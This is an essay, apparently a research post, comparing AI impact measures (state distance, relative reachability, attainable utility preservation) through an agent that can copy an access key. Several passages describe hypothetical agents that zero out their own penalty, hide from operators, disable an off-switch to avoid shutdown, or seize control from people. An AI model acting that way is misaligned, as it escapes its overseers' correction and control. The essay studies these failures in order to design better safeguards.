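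TurnTrout's examples also differ from the access-key example in whose abilities change. Losing your keys or your sight reduces what you can do. When a machine copies a key, the machine gains an ability, and the people around it may not notice. Intuitions about losing your own abilities may not apply to a gain in someone else's.

A closer comparison is a homeowner who learns that a stranger has copied the house key. Most people would change the locks at once, even though nothing in the house has moved, which suggests that people care about gains in the abilities of others. But their reaction depends on what the other person is likely to do with the key. If a trusted neighbor had copied it for emergencies, the neighbor would have gained the same ability, and the homeowner might be grateful. A designer who is unsure what an agent will do is more like the homeowner dealing with the stranger,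 and has reason to penalize the agent for gaining an ability before the agent uses it.

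## Whether a better description of the world or a later penalty is enough

State distance takes little computation and is easy to inspect, so a designer has good reason to try to repair it before replacing it. The designer could add the agent's keys, programs and accounts to the description of the world, penalize an ability only once the agent uses it, or have a system learn the measure from many tasks or from people.

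### Adding abilities to the description

Every capability gain changes some feature of a complete description of the world, so a defender of state distance can argue that the access-key example only shows that the key's weight was too low. If the weight were high enough, the agent would leave the key alone.

That weight is hard to choose. Let β = 1 in the closing case, with the careless reward of 3 for each updated file. Each update is then worth 2 after its penalty, so the key lets the agent earn 18 from the other nine files, and the key's weight must exceed 18 to deter the agent. If the key opened 99 other files, the weight would have to exceed 198, and if somebody changed the lock so that the key opened nothing, no weight would be needed. To set the weight, the designer must work out what the key makes possible, which is the information that a state distance leaves out. A fixed weight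 also gives the same penalty in the open case, where copying the key does not enlarge the option set.

Abilities also combine in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. A username and its password are each useless without the other. If each has a weight of 10, an agent with only the username is penalized 10 even though it can't log in, and an agent with both is penalized 20 no matter how much the account lets it do. The designer could add a feature for the pair, but covering every combination of 20 credentials would take about a million features.

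Labelling the effects of an agent's tools is manageable when the list of tools is short. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office with 18 tools and a simulated shop with 17. Each tool has a label for its effect: it only computes something, reads data, makes a change the agent can correct later, or makes one that nobody can undo. Another entry lists the resources the tool reads and writes. A program can then check an agent's actions against the labels without a human judge.

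These labels already depend on more than the visible change. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains one message. But reading counts as changing nothing. The label describes the tool and not what the agent learns by using it, so opening an email that contains a password gets the same label as opening a lunch invitation.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with harmful side effects. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant, and its designer penalizes the total mass of waste. The AI may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight solves this, because the AI shuts the plant down if the weight is high and may release the toxic waste if it is low. Counting keys has the same flaw as measuring waste by mass, since one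 key to the payroll system can matter more than ten keys to empty folders.

The need for human judgment does not by itself rule out state distance. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably cannot be useful if it ignores what people want. Krakovna gave Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks some water into a swimming pool, which matters only if somebody wanted that particular water. Krakovna suggested that preferences could enter through the description of the world or through weights on the agent's options.

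A list of weighted abilities is therefore a reasonable fix if the list is complete and somebody keeps the weights up to date. It works poorly for an agent that writes its own programs, because the agent can create abilities that nobody thought to list.

### Attainable utilities as coordinates

Turner and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation (AUP), like state distance, measures a distance. They describe each situation by a list of numbers, one for each auxiliary reward, showing how much of that reward the agent could obtain at most. The AUP penalty adds up the absolute differences between the list after the agent's action and the list after a no-op. This is the formula for state distance with attainable utilities in place of features.

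In the access-key example, we can give each file one auxiliary reward, which is 1 if the file ends up in its new version, and ignore discounting. In the closing case, an agent without the key can obtain only the reward for file 1, so its list is a 1 followed by nine 0s. With the key, all ten numbers are 1, so copying the key has a distance of 9. If the key opened 99 other files, each with its own auxiliary reward, the distance would be 99. If the key opened nothing, the distance would be 0, and it is also 0 in the open case. The designer no longer has to work out the weights by hand, because they follow from the transitions.

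Ordinary state distance is a special case of the distance between attainable utilities. With a discount factor of 0, future rewards count for nothing, so a state's attainable utility is just the reward the agent gets there. So if the auxiliary rewards are the features themselves, the distance between attainable utilities is the distance between features. With a discount factor close to 1, the same auxiliary rewards measure what the agent could eventually bring about. In their gridworld tests, Turner and colleagues found that the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving when the discount factor was low, because its attainable utilities then depended on its immediate surroundings.

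The disagreement is therefore about which description to use, not about distance itself. A state-distance measure that uses attainable utilities as features includes the value of the key. But a person or an algorithm must then estimate what the agent could achieve, which takes more work than comparing two descriptions.

Somebody also has to choose the auxiliary rewards. If they all concerned file 1, copying the key would again have a distance of 0. Lindner and colleagues note that designers can use these rewards to specify which side effects they care about, but that designing them for every possible state risks the same mistakes as designing the original reward.

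### Waiting until the agent uses the ability

Another defense is that an unused ability harms nobody. Copying the key changes only one of the eleven features, but overwriting all ten files changes ten, so the agent receives a large penalty if it misuses the key. Waiting until then to apply a large penalty also avoids interfering with ordinary work, since an agent that is supposed to update file 7 has to copy the key first.

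Penalizing only the harm can work fairly well. In the experiments of *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favors for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. Among the favors that served as traps, a penalty on harmful favors reduced the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. An automatic check that traced broken tests to the responsible code did better, lowering the harmful share to 20.7 percent while the agents granted 87 percent of favors. These improvements required no penalty on the agents' abilities, although about a fifth of the trap favors still did harm.

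A later penalty fails if the agent can use its new ability to escape it. In the closing case with β = 2.8, the agent would normally update file 1 and leave the key alone. But suppose the new version of file 10 sets β to zero. The agent can then copy the key, update file 10, and update the other nine files without further penalty. Its reward of 30 minus two penalties of 2.8 leaves 24.4, compared with 0.2 for updating only file 1.

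This calculation assumes that the agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive. An agent that judged its plans by the original formula would still subtract 2.8 for each change. It would expect to lose 0.8 overall and would leave the key alone.

An agent might also gain the ability to avoid correction, like Turner and colleagues' factory robot, which hides from its operators. By the time the agent caused visible damage and incurred a penalty, its designers might have lost control of it.

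The reward for using an ability can also be larger than the penalty. If a mistake in the reward function gives a reward of 1,000 for changing file 7, a penalty of 2.8 will not stop an agent that has the key. A penalty for copying the key would have to be close to 1,000 to stop an agent that knew about the mistake from the start. A smaller penalty would help if the agent discovered the mistake after passing up its only chance to copy the key.

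Amodei and colleagues mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which a high reward could not override. A budget of two changed features would stop the agent from overwriting all ten files, but it would still let the agent copy the key and change file 7. A budget therefore works best when harm grows with the number of changes.

Someone other than the agent may also use the ability. If the agent saves the key in a notes file, a thief could find it a month later and overwrite everything. The stepwise inaction baseline would not penalize the agent when this happens, because the thief would have done the same if the agent had done nothing at its last step. Inaction rollouts could add a penalty when the agent saves the key, but only if the model of the environment predicts the theft. If the model gives the theft a 1% chance, the expected change is only 0.1 files. Rollouts work better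 for a harmful script the agent has scheduled, because the simulation can run the script.

Finally, a designer may want a margin of safety. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that brings its bucket of water into a room with delicate electronics. Entering the room changes little except the positions of the robot and the bucket.

Suppose a spill would ruin 200 devices, each adding 1 to the distance, and the robot estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of spilling the water. The expected distance is 0.2, so with β = 1 the robot takes the shortcut through the room if doing so gains it more than 0.2 in reward. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected damage is 4 devices, and the robot should probably have gone around. A penalty after the spill would count the ruined devices correctly, but too late to prevent the damage.

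A defender can fairly reply that a robot with accurate estimates needs no additional penalty, because it already accounts for the expected damage. The margin of safety from such a penalty is useful to a designer who doubts the estimates or is unsure that the robot will keep its present intentions. But the penalty also prevents some useful work, since a robot that never brings water near electronics cannot mop a room that contains them. Amodei and colleagues list penalizing influence separately from penalizing impact, so a designer could use both.

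Waiting is therefore reasonable when the designers keep control of the agent and its penalty, nobody else can use what the agent has acquired, the agent predicts harm well, and the penalty for misuse stays larger than the reward.

### Learning the measure from tasks or people

Designers could train an impact measure instead of writing one down. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning it across many tasks, with separate parameters for the task and for its side effects. A measure that had produced safe behavior on one task might then be easier to trust on another.

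A system could learn that copying a key matters only if copying one led to harm in its training tasks, or if people objected to the copying. Its input would also have to include the key and some indication of what the key opens.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) was an early attempt at transfer, tested in the SafeLife game. A safety agent trained on one task guided agents on other tasks without further training. In levels with moving patterns, the results were mostly similar to training a new safety agent, and on some metrics they matched or beat an ordinary penalty. But all the tasks came from the same game, and the side effects were disturbed patterns on a grid. The experiments did not test whether the measure would detect a gain in ability.

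*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes learning a penalty from people. A robot can ask a person to approve, correct or rank its actions, to demonstrate a safe action, or to let it track their gaze. It chooses the situations and the type of feedback that it estimates will be most informative. A classifier then predicts whether each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and these carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10. In four simulated environments, this method reduced side effects about as well as the alternatives tested, or better.

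Their definition of side effects covers only "immediate" undesired effects, so copying a key would count only if a person regarded it as undesirable in itself. The choice of features also limits what the robot can learn. In their vase environment, the classifier received only two features, whether there was a vase and whether the floor had a carpet, so no amount of feedback could have taught it about a key.

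Anand and Saisubramanian also assumed that feedback was accurate and mostly simulated it, leaving user studies for later. A real person who sees an agent save a short string of characters may not know what it gives access to.

A system can also estimate future value and still ignore gains. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), the agent estimates the values of states in imagined situations and compares its action with doing nothing. Its penalty averages only the negative changes in value. Copying a key reduces none of the agent's options, so it would normally add nothing to this penalty.

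A system that learns the right caution in training may still not apply it to unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small language model to ask before taking irreversible actions. Before training, it failed to ask 94 times in 498 office tasks, and after training it always asked. In the simulated shop, whose tools were not part of the training, the number of unconfirmed irreversible actions rose from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks, depending on the training data.

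Kovalenko and Redchych explain that the model had associated asking with the names of particular tools. They added the effect labels to the tool descriptions and renamed some of the tools during training. The number fell from 24 to 19, but the overall reduction in violations was not statistically significant.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, found a similar difficulty. They trained a small language model to imitate a larger one on customer-record tasks, in one version with safety requirements that the larger model followed, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in another without them. The table gives the average imitation errors (lower is better).

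| Behavior to imitate | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety requirements | 15.8 | 16.9 |

Slutzky and colleagues also proved that, in many cases within a class of control problems, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best controller that ignores safety. This is evidence against the hope that safe behavior transfers more easily than task skill. But they tested imitation of complete behavior, and a separately trained penalty might transfer better.

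An agent may also learn to exploit errors in a learned measure. According to *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties that a program can verify, a learned judge of compliance only moves the gaming problem into the judge. A designer cannot compensate by relying on the penalty alone. In the same paper, training with a penalty but no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using people's judgment more directly, by having the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This would suit the access key, because an administrator could tell the agent whether to copy it. But if every feature has a weight of 1, copying the key and editing file 1 have the same state distance, so the agent would ask about both or neither. With attainable utilities as coordinates, editing file 1 has a distance of 0, because the agent can reverse the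 edit, while copying the key in the closing case has a distance of 9. The agent could then ask only about the key.

### Choosing a repair

An office agent might have a fixed set of tools and credentials that only an administrator can issue. Its designer can then list its abilities, give each a weight, and revise the weights when access rights change. If the agent also cannot alter its penalty or prevent shutdown, and the files have good backups, the designer can leave most abilities unpenalized until the agent uses them.

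An agent that writes and runs its own programs on an open network does not fit these assumptions. It can create abilities that are not on any list, and other people or programs may be able to use them. A learned measure could help, but its training examples would need to reflect both what agents became able to do and the damage they caused. A measure that could then judge an unfamiliar key correctly would in effect be estimating the agent's option set, even if its designer still called it a distance between states.

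## Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, a deviation measure based on the option set itself. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. It distinguishes a box wedged in a corner from one that is merely out of place. But it counts only losses, so an agent can copy the access key without penalty.

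### Reachability and unreachability

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the robot needs three moves to put a chair back and γᵣ = 0.9, the reachability of the tidy room is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. A room with an intact vase has a reachability of 0 once the vase is broken.

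When outcomes are uncertain, one can compute reachability one step at a time. For example, the washing machine cleans an object nine times in ten. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachability R of "clean" from "dirty" satisfies R = 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × R), so R is about 0.89. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is *undiscounted* and equals the highest probability of ever reaching the state. For the washing machine this is 1, because the agent can keep pressing the button until the object is clean.

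The simplest penalty based on reachability is *unreachability*, which is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). Without discounting, it penalizes only changes that the agent may be unable to reverse. But it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. If the task itself requires an irreversible step, such as breaking an egg, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire. The Future of Life Institute calls this a "what the hell effect".

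### The Box environment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this effect in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Both routes therefore have an unreachability of 1, and the agent has no reason to take the longer one.

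The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects an entry after each step. They received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every move. They gradually stopped exploring at random over 9,000 episodes, then followed their best estimates for another 1,000. A score of 0 means the agent pushed the box into the corner, and 1 means it took the safe route. The scores are averages over 20 random seeds.

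Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, no better than having no penalty. Relative reachability and the attainable utility measure both scored close to 1 with all three. The choice of baseline made no difference here, so unreachability's failure must come from the deviation measure. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a range of penalty weights worked in this environment, but that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex ones.

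### Averaging over all states

Relative reachability avoids the all-or-nothing penalty by considering every state y that the agent might want to reach:

d(s; b) = average over all y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

As before, s is the actual state and b is the baseline. Pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is anywhere else. Pushing it to the right cuts off fewer states, so the penalty is smaller.

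Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty without discounting is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75.

The penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. In a room with a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25, and the eleventh less than 0.0005. After breaking ten vases, the agent has almost as little reason to spare the next one as it would under the unreachability measure.

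### The access key

In the closing case, an agent that has passed up the key can reach two of the 2,048 states, one with file 1 old and one with it new. An agent with the key can reach all 2,048, because it can switch any file and delete its copy of the key.

Copying the key therefore makes 2,046 more states reachable without making any unreachable. Each of these states contributes max(0 − 1, 0) = 0 to the average, so the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 for any other action that leaves the agent able to reach every state at least as well as from the baseline.

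Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that takes the absolute difference, |R(b; y) − R(s; y)|, so that gains count as much as losses. Under this version, each of the 2,046 new states in the closing case contributes 1. The table gives the penalty for copying the key under both versions, first without discounting and then with γᵣ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments.

| Version | Closing case | Open case |
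|---|---|---|
| Losses only, undiscounted | 0 | 0 |
| Losses only, γᵣ = 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Absolute differences, undiscounted | 2,046/2,048 ≈ 0.999 | 0 |
| Absolute differences, γᵣ = 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.0095 |

The tiny penalties in the second row arise because an agent with the key needs one more step, deleting the key, to get back to a state without it, and they don't depend on what the key opens.

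Suppose again that the designer has carelessly set a reward of 3 for each updated file. Under the standard measure without discounting, the agent copies the key and updates all ten files, whatever the weight β. The updates incur no penalty either, because the agent can reverse them. Under the absolute version, a β above about 27 stops the agent from copying the key, and the agent can still update file 1 without a penalty.

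The standard measure even gives the agent a reason to keep the key. With the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that deletes its copy of the key in the closing case loses access to 2,046 states that it could still have reached if it had done nothing. The penalty for deleting the key is 0.999, although there was no penalty for acquiring it.

Relative reachability deliberately leaves out gains in what an agent can bring about. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to prevent damage, and breaking a vase or trapping a box reduces what an agent can bring about. Counting gains changes how an agent behaves when someone tries to switch it off, but it can also discourage useful changes. A commenter under *towards a new impact measure* (TurnTrout, 2018) considered the treatment of gains the biggest difference between relative reachability and TurnTrout's proposal, and was unsure whether penalizing gains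 was a good idea.

### Abilities already within reach

Without discounting, even the absolute version gives a penalty of 0 in the open case. Reachability is a maximum over all policies, including the one that fetches the key first, so the baseline agent already counts as able to reach all 2,048 states.

Any measure built on what an optimal agent could do registers an ability when the ability comes within reach, so the measure doesn't change when the agent later acquires it. Attainable utility gives 0 in the open case for the same reason.

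This result is defensible because copying a key that stays available is not a capability gain. Discounting also restores a small penalty for the step that the agent saves, about a hundredth of the penalty in the closing case. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the administrator will clear the folder, as assumed earlier, the undiscounted penalty for copying the key is about 0.1.

The defense depends on a model that includes such chances. The same commenters also discussed a larger-scale case, in which an agent is almost certain it could seize control from people, but people will soon put it in a box. TurnTrout replied that seizing control would bring a heavy penalty, because by default the agent would end up in the box. This is a closing case, and if nobody were going to box the agent, its ability to take control would already be part of the baseline, so actually taking control would add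 much less.

Relative reachability can also miss what an agent gains by reading a password. Reachability is a maximum over all policies, and one of those policies types the correct password even if the agent has never seen it. If the state description leaves out what the agent knows, reading the password therefore doesn't increase reachability. To count what the agent learns, the designer would have to restrict the maximum to policies that use only information the agent has.

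### Practical limits

Computing the measure exactly requires knowing the reachability between all pairs of states. The access-key example has about 4.2 million pairs, and each additional file quadruples the number. With 30 files there would be more than four quintillion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, or having the agent learn policies for reaching a variety of distinct states. They also define a variant that gives partial credit for getting close to a target, but it needs a distance between states, so the designer again has to decide which features matter.

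The experiments also relied on a perfect model of the environment to find out what would have happened after a no-op, but the agents estimated reachability from experience. At first they treated all states as unreachable from one another, and after each move they added the paths it had revealed. An agent that had never used the key would therefore estimate that the key opens nothing, and even the absolute version would miss almost the whole gain. The estimate also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

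Every state has equal weight in the average. If the key opened only file 2, copying it in the closing case would add six states, and the absolute penalty would be about 0.003, even if file 2 held the company's payroll. By contrast, copying a key to nine shopping lists would have a penalty of 0.999. Overman and Bayati describe relative reachability as protecting the agent's ability to reach "desirable states", but the standard formula doesn't distinguish desirable states from others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning suitable weights from human feedback. They also note that reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for anything else the agent gives up, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if taking that step would lose the agent a great deal of reward.

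The result also depends on how the world is described. If the description included the position of every air molecule, an agent could hardly ever return to an earlier state. Krakovna said on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that people care about, such as whether a vase is red or green. Krakovna hoped that agents would learn such features while doing tasks for people, but had not tried to build a measure based on them.

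### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar measure from the concern that side effects could prevent the agent from doing something else people later want in the same place. For example, it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a state chosen uniformly at random. The value of a task is γ raised to the number of steps it would take, which is the reachability of that state.

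In its basic form, the method rewards capability gains. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the extra reward as depending on the agent's *own* ability to complete the tasks. If the agent receives this reward once, at the end of its current task, and there is no discounting, the reward in the closing case is β × 2/2,048 without the key and β with it. An agent with no other use for the key would copy it to gain almost all of β.

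The basic form also gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because once a person eats it, all future tasks involving sushi become impossible. Krakovna warned on AXRP that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment and prevent people from eliminating options.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent receives the reward only when both have reached the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that needs two steps while the reference agent needs five receives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of 0.9², or 0.81. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the real agent receives no reward.

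The cap stops the agent from gaining by saving the sushi, but it also stops the method from detecting the key. In the closing case, the reference agent can reach only two states, so the extra reward is β × 2/2,048 whether or not the real agent has the key. In a deterministic environment, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. For each task, the relative reachability penalty is the reference agent's value minus the capped value. Since the real agent can't change the reference agent's value, raising the capped value has the same effect as lowering the penalty. Using the inaction baseline instead of the stepwise one is an improvement, because an agent that has copied the key and left the files as they were can then delete its copy without losing any reward.

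Krakovna and colleagues compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They chose the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. When a neural network estimated the values, they chose the highest β at which the agent kept at least 90 percent of the task reward. Unlike the tuning in the earlier experiments, this requires no hidden score for safe behavior. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the last two environments, the agent had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where they would get stuck.

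| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a reference agent avoided every unwanted act in the environments where it could run, but it couldn't handle three or more boxes. The neural network could, and it prevented about two thirds of the side effects. None of these environments contained anything like the access key, so the results are evidence about preventing damage but not about limiting the abilities an agent gains.

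The guarantee against interference also holds only in deterministic environments. Suppose a person has a one-in-ten chance of walking in and knocking over the vase. If chance events occur independently for the real agent and the reference agent, both vases survive with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The real agent can raise this to 0.9 by locking the person out, so it again has a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the two agents under the same chance events. They could do this in a simulator by reusing its random numbers, but they did not know how to do it in the real world.

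## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the long list of states in relative reachability with a short list of reward functions. It penalizes an action for changing how much of each reward the agent could obtain. TurnTrout proposed it in 2018 to address more than side effects such as broken vases. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a safe impact measure would make even arbitrarily intelligent agents with the wrong goals do small bad things instead of big ones.

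### The penalty and its scale

The designer first supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent never receives. For each one, the agent estimates the action value Q as if that reward were its only goal. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, no-op)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, no-op)|

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at the same step, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. It uses the absolute value of the difference, so gains in ability count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues tested this choice separately in an environment with an off-switch.

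The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards and on how many there are. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale, and the agent receives

task reward − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The usual scale is the total auxiliary value after a no-op, Q₁(s, no-op) + … + Qₙ(s, no-op), which must be positive. The weight λ has the same role as β in the earlier formulas.

### Penalties for copying the access key

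In the access-key example, let each file have an auxiliary reward that is 1 for every step that begins with the file in its new version, and let γ = 0.99. If a file stays in its new version from now on, the discounted total of its reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The figures below come from applying the formula to this example, not from an experiment.

In the closing case, if the agent copies the key now, it can switch file 7 on the next step and collect the reward from the step after that, which is worth 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. If it does nothing, it loses its only chance to get the key, and the attainable reward is 0. The difference is 98.01 for each of the nine files that need the key. File 1 adds nothing, because the agent can switch it on the next step either way.

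In the open case, an agent that does nothing on the first step can still copy the key on the second and switch file 7 on the third. That is worth 0.99³ × 100 = 97.03, so the difference is only 0.98 per file. Editing file 1 immediately raises the value for that file's reward from 98.01 to 99 and does not change the values for the other files' rewards.

| First step | Penalty, closing case | Penalty, open case | Scaled, closing case | Scaled, open case |
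|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch file 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Copy the key | 882.09 | 8.82 | 9.0 | 0.0091 |

Under state distance, copying the key and editing file 1 both score 1. Under AUP, the penalty for copying the key is about nine times the penalty for editing file 1 in the open case and almost 900 times in the closing case.

Before scaling, the penalty for copying is a hundred times larger in the closing case than in the open one. This factor is 1/(1 − γ), because an agent that does nothing loses the reward forever in the closing case but only one step of it in the open case. The absolute version of relative reachability gave nearly the same ratio. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the administrator clears the shared folder before the next step, the penalty in the open case rises from 8.82 to about 96.

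A result in the appendix of the SafeLife study by Turner and colleagues explains why the open case has such a small penalty. If an agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. In the open case, the agent can copy or delete the key in one step, so the limit is 1 per auxiliary reward. In the closing case, it can delete the key but never get it back, so the only limit is 100.

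### Choosing the weight and the scale

Suppose again that the designer has carelessly set a reward of 3 for each updated file. In the closing case, the key lets the agent earn 27 from the other nine files, and the scaled penalty for copying it is 9λ, so a λ above about 3 stops the agent from copying the key. The agent still edits file 1 as long as λ is below about 297, because the penalty for that edit is only about 0.01λ. With state distance, the useful range of the weight was only 2.7 to 3, and it shrank when the key opened more files. With AUP, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of files the key opens, so the lower limit stays at about 3.

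In the open case, a weight in this range does not stop the agent. With λ = 100, the penalty is 0.9 for copying the key and about 0.1 for each edit, so the agent updates all ten files. It could have reached those files from the beginning, and it can reverse every edit.

The scale also has odd effects. If the auxiliary rewards are never negative, the scaled penalty for losing everything is 1, but the penalty for gains has no upper limit. In the closing case, the scaled penalty is 9 for copying the key and only 0.9 for deleting it afterwards, because the agent's total auxiliary value is ten times as large when it has the key.

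Adding a constant to all the auxiliary rewards changes the scaled penalty, although multiplying them all by the same number does not. If each reward paid an extra 1 at every step, the scale in the closing case would rise from 98 to 1,098, and the scaled penalty for copying the key would fall from 9 to 0.8, even though the agent's abilities would be the same. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing by the penalty for some mild action. If the mild action is editing file 1, the penalty for copying the key is 891 times the penalty for the edit in the closing case and about 9 times in the open case.

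Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their tests, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, it never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so every auxiliary value fell to zero, the scaled penalty was 1, and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ.

### Opportunities that close later

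The one-step comparison can give a tiny penalty to an action with very large consequences. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it selects an action called "disable" within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. Disabling the switch at the first step keeps the agent on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with γ = 0.99. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the second, and Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1. (By their definitions the agent that waits is never off either, so the penalty would even be 0.)

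The same problem arises with the access key if the administrator logs out after the second step instead of the first. Copying the key at the first step then incurs a penalty of 8.82, as in the open case, because the agent could still copy it one step later. Copying it at the second step incurs a penalty of 882. An agent that wants the key therefore incurs a hundredth of the penalty if it copies it early.

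Inaction rollouts correct this by comparing what the agent could obtain after copying the key and then waiting several steps with what it could obtain after only waiting. The administrator has logged out by the end of the wait, so the penalty is about as large as in the closing case. If the key stays in the shared folder indefinitely, rollouts make no difference, because the agent can still fetch it after any wait.

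### Learning the penalty

The basic version of AUP needs no model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of action values for each auxiliary reward and one more for the combined reward, which is the task reward minus the scaled penalty. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in a new state.
2. For each auxiliary reward, it computes a target, which is the reward for this step plus γ times the highest action value it currently expects in the new state. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) some of the way towards the target.
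3. It computes the penalty for a from its current auxiliary estimates, divides by the scale, and subtracts λ times the result from the task reward.
4. It updates the action value for the combined reward in the same way, and uses this table to choose its actions.

The combined reward changes during training because it depends on estimates that the agent is still improving. Turner and colleagues proved that learning still converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. The auxiliary values converge first, then the penalty and the scale, and finally the values of the combined reward.

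As with relative reachability, an agent that has never used the key estimates that it opens nothing, so the penalty for copying it is zero at first. After the agent has used the key to switch file 7, the value of the new version passes back one step at a time, first to switching the file and then to copying the key. The agent has to experiment with the key in training before AUP can discourage it from copying the key later. Turner and colleagues therefore warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

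### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability and attainable utility *value-difference measures*. Both compute several values for the baseline state and the actual state, apply a function f to each difference, and add up the results with weights:

d(s; b) = sum over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

| Measure | Values Vₓ | Weight wₓ | Function f |
|---|---|---|---|
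| Relative reachability | Reachability of each possible state | 1/number of states | Decreases only |
| Attainable utility | Attainable amount of each auxiliary reward | 1/number of rewards, or 1/scale | Absolute difference |

Attainable utility preservation becomes relative reachability if the designer creates one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and penalizes only decreases in attainable utility. If the agent can collect this reward only once, and reaching the state takes N steps, the attainable utility is γᴺ, which is the state's reachability.

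Krakovna and colleagues give the condition that the agent cannot reach the state again later in the same episode. This condition fails in the access-key example, because the agent can stay in a state by doing nothing and collect the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, the attainable utility is then a hundred times the reachability. Turner and colleagues capped the values at 1 in their experiments to deal with this.

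AUP also lets the designer weight some outcomes more than others. Suppose the key opens only file 2, which holds the company's payroll. In the closing case, the absolute version of relative reachability gave a penalty of about 0.003 for copying the key, because the key adds so few states. Under AUP, the unscaled penalty is 98, and it rises to 9,801 if the designer sets the payroll reward at 100 per step instead of 1.

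AUP also needs fewer estimates than relative reachability. In the open case, each of the 2,048 states has 13 possible actions, so ten auxiliary rewards require about 266,000 action values. Relative reachability requires estimates for 4.2 million pairs of states. Each additional file roughly doubles the number of action values for a fixed set of rewards, but quadruples the number of pairs.

### Random auxiliary rewards in gridworlds

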